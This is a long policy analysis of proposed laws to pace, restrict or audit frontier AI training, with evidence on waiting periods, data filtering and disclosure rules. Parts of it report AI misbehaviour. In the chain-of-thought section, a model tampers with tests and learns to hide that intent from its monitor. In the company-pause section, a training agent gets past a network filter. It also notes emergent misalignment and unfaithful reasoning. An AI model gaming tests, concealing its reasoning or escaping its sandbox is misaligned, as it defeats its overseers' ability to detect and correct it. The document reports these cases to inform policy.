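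Anthropic's own rule gives assessors 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Alignment research (work on making models behave as their developers intend), security work and other safety research are exempt. The Straits Times notes that the period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the law. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

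The safety exemption makes sense, since people looking for faults in the best tool should have access to it. But it could become a large loophole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as safety research and helped turn text predictors into successful products. A better method for scoring honesty may likewise improve scoring in general. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic decides which of its own work counts as safety. Under a statute, someone else would need to decide, perhaps the embedded evaluators Amodei also wants.

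#### Whether 60 to 90 days is enough

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, said Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams. Two groups have tried to put numbers on the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculation on the same group's model of AI progress. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

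| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

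The delays are short because staff continue their research during the wait with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In the toy calculation above, all work stopped for 60 days, and the real rule would have a much weaker effect.

These figures all come from one family of models with wide uncertainty, so they aren't independent, and a model of technology that doesn't exist yet deserves limited trust. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Even so, the results are a problem for Amodei by the standard he set in his September essay, which argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". A one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months if the 126-day figure scaled up in proportion, but in these results each extra day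 of waiting adds less delay than the one before. The agency's power to extend the period therefore matters more than the initial 60 or 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, would stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the dangerous level of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Casar answered the essay by calling again for a ban on AI too powerful to control. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and he thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. His group's model suggests that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the acceleration, the 14-day wait would set back dangerous capabilities more than the company's six-week delay in pretraining, which sets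 them back by only two or three days.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, largely agrees with the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it, because the one federal bill the company has backed would have limited the government's power to block models. A legislator could adopt the waiting period without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere.

#### Whether the plan hands power to regulators

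Other critics have the opposite complaint and fear the regulator more than self-improving AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also expected large laboratories with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a piece about the September essay, Karpf (2026) shares some of this suspicion from the other side of politics. He thinks the industry needs regulation but questions whether its apparent leader should set the terms.

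The complaint about officials applies more strongly to Khanna's agency, which could refuse permission to train, than to a wait that ends on a known date. Under Amodei's proposal, officials would have discretion mainly over which models are capable enough to count and whether to extend the wait. Congress could limit this discretion by capping extensions and letting companies appeal, but a low cap would also prevent the longer delays that the modelling suggests are necessary.

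The complaint about incumbents doesn't fit the waiting period very well. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leaders and leaves a start-up that is catching up alone. Licences and compulsory insurance are more likely to protect large companies, because a start-up has less money to pay for them. (Anthropic might still gain if the law slowed a rival that was about to overtake it.)

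Another argument for a statute is that it would impose the same wait on every company, including Google and Anthropic. Amodei wrote that America's leading laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits 60 days alone could lose much of its lead. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

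A US ban would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The article concludes that limits on computation or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This is somewhat reassuring for a delay of two or three months, but much less so for the many years of slowing down that Lifland thinks safety requires, which is why he wants an international deal.

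### Training on a model's written reasoning

The waiting period gives people time to check a model, and another possible law would protect one of the easiest ways to check it. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read those steps and sometimes find a plain statement that the model intends to cheat.

Developers can spoil this evidence by accident. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. A second model read its reasoning and caught much of the cheating. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but learned to keep its intention out of its reasoning,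 which made the monitor much less useful.

Baker and his colleagues therefore recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning itself and score what the model does instead. A law could require this by forbidding anyone to adjust a frontier model based on the contents of its private reasoning. The rule would burden developers fairly little, since they could still train the final answer and hide the raw reasoning from customers. Compliance would also be relatively clear-cut, because the scoring program either receives the reasoning text or doesn't. None of the bills discussed so far seems to contain such a rule.

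OpenAI adopted a similar policy when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. It said it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or users' preferences if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. Anthropic has also treated training pressure on reasoning as something to avoid, but in April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had given its scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Strict liability would make a bug like that an offence, and a company facing prosecution might keep quiet about the next one. A rule that punished deliberate training or concealment, and required companies to report mistakes, would probably preserve more information.

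The case for criminal law is weaker than the case for the practice. Written reasoning is already an incomplete record. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Scoring final answers or rewarding brevity can also change the reasoning indirectly. A developer might have the model reason in strings of numbers instead of readable text, which would comply with the rule but defeat its purpose. For now, a professional standard that developers can revise seems a better fit than a statute, though it depends on companies following it under pressure.

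### Company pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some reinforcement learning without having to shut down all training. This counts against one objection to all these rules, that training is too tangled for anyone to stop one kind and let the rest continue. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings, with tasks and scoring, in which a model practises) for several weeks.

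The companies chose these categories themselves, though, and had no reason to manipulate them. "Higher-risk" is a judgement that a safety team can make and then revise within days. If a statute used the term, a company that wanted to continue training would have a strong incentive to argue that its environments were low-risk. No outsider appears to have tested how Anthropic sorted its environments.

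In September, OpenAI drew a clearer boundary at tool use after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models. An inspector could check the software to see whether a model in training can run programs or reach a network. But nearly all training for programming and office work involves tool use, which OpenAI said it was defining broadly, so a permanent ban with the same boundary would forbid much of what the companies now do.

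## The case for banning training for a harmful purpose or on harmful data

Purpose-based bans are much narrower than rules on the size or method of training. Some lawmakers have already written such offences, which very few people would want to commit.

The clearest case is a man who downloads a free image generator and fine-tunes it on photographs of child sexual abuse. He might need only a few dozen pictures and an evening on a gaming computer, so a threshold of 10^25 operations would not cover him. People can agree that he is doing something wrong without predicting the future of AI. To prove his intent, a prosecutor could use the kinds of evidence police already collect in fraud cases, such as the folder of training images, his messages to buyers and his advertisement for the finished model. Under such a ban, a company training a chatbot or a weather model would have no forms to file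 and no waiting period.

Existing laws already prohibit making things for a harmful purpose. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, someone who makes or adapts an article for use in fraud can go to prison for up to ten years, even if nobody has yet used it to cheat anyone. The bans in the biological and chemical weapons treaties also depend on purpose.

### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse, or for helping to create them. Possessing or supplying such a generator is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The section does not mention training, so someone who built a generator by merging two existing models could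 also commit the offence.

Britain had already banned AI-generated child abuse images, but not the specialised models that produce them. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models using abuse images or the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, found an anonymous web page linking to models of 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024.

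The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and the words "for use" mostly support this. A company doesn't make a general image model for use in child abuse just because a customer might misuse it to produce an illegal picture. Baroness Kidron and three other peers wanted general developers to have a duty too. Their amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, would have required online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that someone could use them to create abuse images. The section Parliament enacted contains no such duty.

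The obvious way to test whether a model can produce abuse images is to prompt it for some, which is itself a crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets the Secretary of State authorise testers and give them a defence, with conditions that the government can change or withdraw. This power took effect on 29 June 2026 under the Act's commencement rules. But the generator offence needs separate regulations to bring it into force, and in late July the official text still listed it as not in force.

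A companion offence on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people, has been in force since 29 June and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Its test is stricter: under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, someone makes a tool for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that was its purpose. A developer who said he had built his program for swimwear advertisements could still be convicted if its name, marketing and behaviour all suggested otherwise. He would have a defence if he proved that he had taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. The Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

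The reasonable-person test makes convictions easier, but it also affects more ordinary business activity. A company with a general image model now has a reason to keep records of its safeguards, in case a jury judges the product more harshly than its designers did.

### Tennessee's felony for training companions

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) shows how quickly a purpose-based ban can lose its narrowness. Senator Becky Massey filed the Senate bill in December 2025. It would have made it an offence to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" for any of eight purposes:

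- to encourage or support suicide
- to encourage or support criminal homicide
- to provide emotional support
- to develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion
- to act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional, or give information as if it were one
- to act as a sentient human, or interact in a way that makes a user feel they could become friends
- to encourage people to isolate themselves from family, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
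- to simulate a human being, including in "appearance, voice, or other mannerisms"

Each violation would have been a Class A felony, the same category as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years. A victim could also have sued for $150,000 or actual damages, plus punitive damages. A court could have ordered the developer to retrain the system and to switch it off until the fault was corrected.

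Hardly anyone defends training a chatbot to encourage suicide, but many people want one that listens when they are upset, and a pleasant voice assistant simulates human mannerisms by design. National Law Review warned that the bill would turn mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot into felonies. The bill excluded customer-service bots, simple video-game characters and some smart speakers from its definition of a "chatbot", but the offence covered artificial intelligence in general, so the exclusions may have protected nobody.

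The word "knowingly" was also a problem, because it might have covered only developers who set out to produce a companion, or also those who knew that some users would treat a general assistant as a friend. *Research Plan* (2026), from the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, describes the bill in the broader way, as covering training that "might cause" one of the harms. The plan also notes that developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt, which makes it hard to say what they knowingly trained it to do.

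The Senate removed the felony on 23 April 2026 by replacing the bill's whole text with an advisory council on AI, and the House then replaced the council with a TACIR study, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The House passed its version 88 to 0 and the Senate accepted it 26 to 4, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. The governor signed it on 22 May, and the report is due by 31 January 2027. Another Tennessee law from that session forbids chatbots from presenting themselves to the public as qualified mental health professionals. It addresses one of Massey's eight purposes by regulating how the product behaves, which a regulator can check without asking why anyone trained it.

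### The European Union's ban on sale and use

The EU's AI Act also forbids AI for certain purposes, but its bans apply only after training. Article 5 prohibits marketing, putting into service or using AI systems for practices such as social scoring, in which officials or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them badly as a result. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is put on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company could therefore train a social-scoring system in the EU without breaching Article 5, provided it did not release or use the system.

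This year legislators extended the list to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December.

Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the new ban applies if a system's intended purpose is to produce this material, or if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* lists the safeguards suggested in the regulation's recitals, including training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

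The part about foreseeable results covers general models that nobody designed for abuse, which the British generator offence deliberately excludes. Applying it to sales is easier to justify than applying it to training, because a company can test and repair a finished system before selling it.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but says that legislators rushed the added bans through the wrong procedure. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes. EDRi also complains that companies may still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. A ban on training would close that gap, because a company would commit the offence before it exported the system.

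### Keeping hazardous biology out of training data

A law could restrict the data used to train a model rather than the purpose of the training. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in biology. A language model might learn from published papers how to make a virus more dangerous, and a specialised model trained on genetic sequences might learn to design one.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Science* in February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, with restrictions only on the small share most useful for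 designing dangerous pathogens, such as measurements of how mutations help a virus spread or escape immunity. The scheme would control access to the data but would not by itself make training a crime.

The value of banning harmful data depends on how much less a model can do without it. The best experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data that software had filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The models trained on filtered data did far worse on tests of knowledge about biological threats and just as well on unrelated tests.

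The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. This is a strong result, but the attack took little compute. By the usual formula, it takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 chip, so a determined group could train for much longer if it could find enough text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an assistant with a search engine might look up what its developers had left out of the training data.

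Anthropic got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its filter removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. The two experiments used different filters, models and tests, but they suggest that a statute requiring "filtering" without a standard for its results could achieve little.

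The evidence is less encouraging for genetic models. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. The altered model was also slightly better than chance at identifying variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data contained no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

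Filtering dangerous data out of training works best while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download them, the law would also have to forbid people from adding the data back through further training, and investigators would need a way to prove what data a person had used. Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists, because the data that help an attacker predict immune escape also help a vaccine designer predict it.

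### Orders against training on personal data

Regulators have already halted some AI training under data-protection laws that were not written for that purpose. Training on people's posts or photographs counts as processing personal data, so data-protection authorities can intervene before a model exists. Such training harms the people whose data a company takes, whatever the model does later.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using public posts from its social networks to train AI, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it didn't comply. The authority objected that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it hard to opt out and included children's posts. Meta withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil for a time. On 30 August, the authority lifted the order and let the training go ahead after Meta agreed to notify users,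 simplify the opt-out form and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being.

In August 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the company from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made that promise permanent, though it covered only those posts. The commission opened a formal inquiry into X's training in April 2025.

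In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on public posts in Europe at the Irish regulator's request. It began the training in May 2025, days after a court in Cologne refused to block it, and provided a form for people who objected.

These cases show that a regulator can stop a particular kind of training within days when the company is large, has local users and has announced its plans. The Brazilian order and the Irish lawsuit both ended in conditions on data, and the companies kept building models throughout. Privacy law requires a company to have a lawful basis for using the data and to treat people fairly, so a company can usually comply by offering better notices and choices. The law gives a regulator little help against a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

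### Deleting the model

A company that is fined after it has finished its unlawful training may still keep a valuable product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the algorithms as well as the data. It first did so in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, and several settlements followed.

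| Company | Year | Main allegation | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Models and algorithms developed with users' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | The data and algorithms derived from them |
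| Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company | 2023 | Let staff view private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Images and algorithms derived from them |

Because these companies settled, it is unclear how far a court would let the FTC go against a company that contested its case. None of the orders involved a frontier model. A face-recognition tool built from one app's photographs is clearly connected to them, and a small company can survive losing it. A frontier model learns from trillions of tokens, and destroying it over one unlawful dataset could waste hundreds of millions of dollars of lawful work. When Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to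 destroy pirated copies of their books but did not have to destroy any models.

Deletion suits a purpose-based ban much better. If someone trained the whole model to produce abuse images, the model has no lawful part for a court to preserve. But deletion works only if the authorities can find every copy, which is unlikely once a seller has distributed the weights.

Political will to use the remedy has weakened in Washington. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened AI innovation. The order concerned fake reviews, not model deletion, but setting it aside suggests that the commission has become less willing to restrict AI companies. European regulators have become more open to the remedy, at least in principle. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that national authorities could order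 a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

### Harmful abilities that nobody trained for

A ban based on purpose works well when someone deliberately adapts a tool to cause harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a program that the researchers' company used to invent medicines, and that normally penalised toxic molecules. For a conference on weapons, the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Because the change left the software almost the same, a rule based on purpose would distinguish the two uses much more clearly than one based on size or method, although the researchers would need an exemption.

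General models are the serious problem for this view. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company had not trained it specifically to attack computers. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing the flaws. A prosecutor who searched Anthropic's files for evidence that it intended to build a hacking tool would find only that its engineers were trying to make the model good at programming.

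Rules on data have a similar problem. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests in the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A regulator checking the code against a list of forbidden samples could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

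A purpose-based ban probably wouldn't have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face either, since nothing suggests that OpenAI trained its agents to attack that company. Someone who thinks the gravest danger comes from accidents at leading laboratories will therefore find these laws useful but not a response to their main concern.

A legislature could extend the offence to developers who foresee a harmful ability without wanting it. The EU has a similar rule for intimate images, but it applies to a system that a company is ready to release. If the same test applied to training, it might cover every leading laboratory, because a company that trains a model to program better can foresee that the model will also be better at hacking. The narrow ban would then be about as broad as the one that Sanders and Casar proposed, and it would have no numerical threshold for when it applied.

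## The case for regulating risk and release and leaving training lawful

Most bipartisan AI bills would let companies train the models they want but require them to test those models and report accidents. In an emergency, an official or a judge could order a company to switch a model off.

### Why training may be the wrong thing to ban

The title of a 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, states one argument against a ban. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will go to customers or to fraud victims. The harm depends on who sends it and on whether the recipients' mail service blocks it. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in September 2024 when he vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have regulated models by their cost and computation. He objected that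 the bill applied regardless of whether the models were deployed in high-risk settings.

The same weights can also be useful or dangerous depending on who has access to them. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, but let selected companies use it to find and repair flaws. A ban on training it would have prevented those repairs too. The argument is weaker for a model that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July without a malicious user, although this was possible only because their test environment had a hole in it.

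A ban also delays whatever good the forbidden models would have done. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and better safety. Suppose a six-month pause delayed treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, so that 50,000 more people died. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000. The lost benefits of a short pause should therefore persuade hardly anyone except people who think the danger is minute or that a pause wouldn't reduce it. The loss may also be smaller than this, because Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and he expects AI to overload them. A permanent ban is harder to defend this way, because the lost benefits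 would keep growing.

Legislators may also ban the wrong thing. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. When Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law, it argued that regulators should be able to update their rules as the technology changes. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI models, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom 2026).

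The alternatives to a ban don't completely avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computation would not be covered. But wrongly covering a harmless model does much less damage under a testing law than under a ban, because the company has to pay for audits rather than abandon the model.

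### Who opposes a ban

Some opponents doubt the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. People who think this way have little reason to want compulsory testing either. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

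Trump's policy relies mainly on voluntary commitments. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that he asked for early access to AI models in Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause denying that the relevant section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The clause stops officials from treating the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it doesn't bind Congress, and a president can amend his own orders.

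The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord, and neither it nor the order gives anyone the power to stop a training run.

Yet ten days after the order, the administration forced two models off the market. Anthropic announced on 12 June that the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Institute for Law & AI explained that in practice this meant withdrawing public access to Fable entirely. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access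 the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Institute and the Center for American Progress both describe the result as de facto licensing, and the Institute concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework.

The episode also helps explain why a second group of opponents fears what officials would do with power over AI. The administration had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company challenged in court, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. The designation followed Anthropic's questions about how the military was using its AI. A president who could refuse permission to train could ruin a company he disliked. But a fixed limit on computation, like a fixed waiting period, would leave officials less room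 for favouritism than the power to decide which models are too risky to release.

Others in this group worry that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The News International points out that Anthropic would be subject to the thresholds it drafted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's published plan to copy the state disclosure laws into federal law and then override the states. Leading companies that propose rules may prefer ones they already follow.

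The third group accepts the danger but thinks testing is the better response. In June, Amodei proposed an approach based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks that aircraft are safe before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to be able to block a model that failed. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. He accepted that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than an aeroplane, which could justify stricter rules. By November he was also proposing a compulsory waiting period.

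### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

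Neither law can stop a training run before it starts. Both states considered stricter rules. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers, before they began training, to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped this rule when it brought the act into line with California's law.

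Disclosure can still restrict training indirectly. A California developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it can be fined if it promises not to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards and then does so. The company can avoid this by promising very little, or by changing its framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

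Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would bar developers from deploying one without taking part in the testing. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused, or deployed a system without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

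The duty to take part would apply as soon as a company took steps to begin a training run, but the Secretary of Energy could not forbid the run. The Secretary also could not stop a developer that had cooperated fully from deploying a system that failed every test, because the bill sets no pass mark.

The programme is meant to give Congress evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is a long time in AI, but the annual updates to the plan would give Congress earlier chances to act.

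### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much larger bill. On 4 June they released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft on subjects ranging from school lessons to cybersecurity. Its safety rules would have required large developers to publish frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report incidents within 15 days. The main disclosure section would have expired after three years, and the draft had no section on emergency orders.

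The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil-society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

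Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its heavier duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Additional duties |
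|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said that tying the rules to spending would spare smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If so, the objection about capture is weaker here.

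A verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. This builds the argument about lost benefits into the law, because a very useful model could lawfully carry more risk than a trivial one. The verifier would also have to compare, say, new medicines with a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no accepted method for doing so.

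#### Whether it could stop a run

The bill's registration rule comes closest to controlling the start of a training run. A large developer could not develop a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill doesn't let officials reject a statement because the planned model is dangerous. The penalty for going ahead without filing is $10,000 a day, while a run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day.

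The emergency power is much stronger. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding of danger. Anyone bound by an order who violated it could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

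This power could interrupt training, but it probably couldn't prevent most runs from starting. The bill defines a frontier model as one already trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that the Secretary has no power over a model that doesn't exist yet. However, an order against an existing model would also cover any later model trained largely on its outputs or weights, though perhaps not a successor that the company built from scratch.

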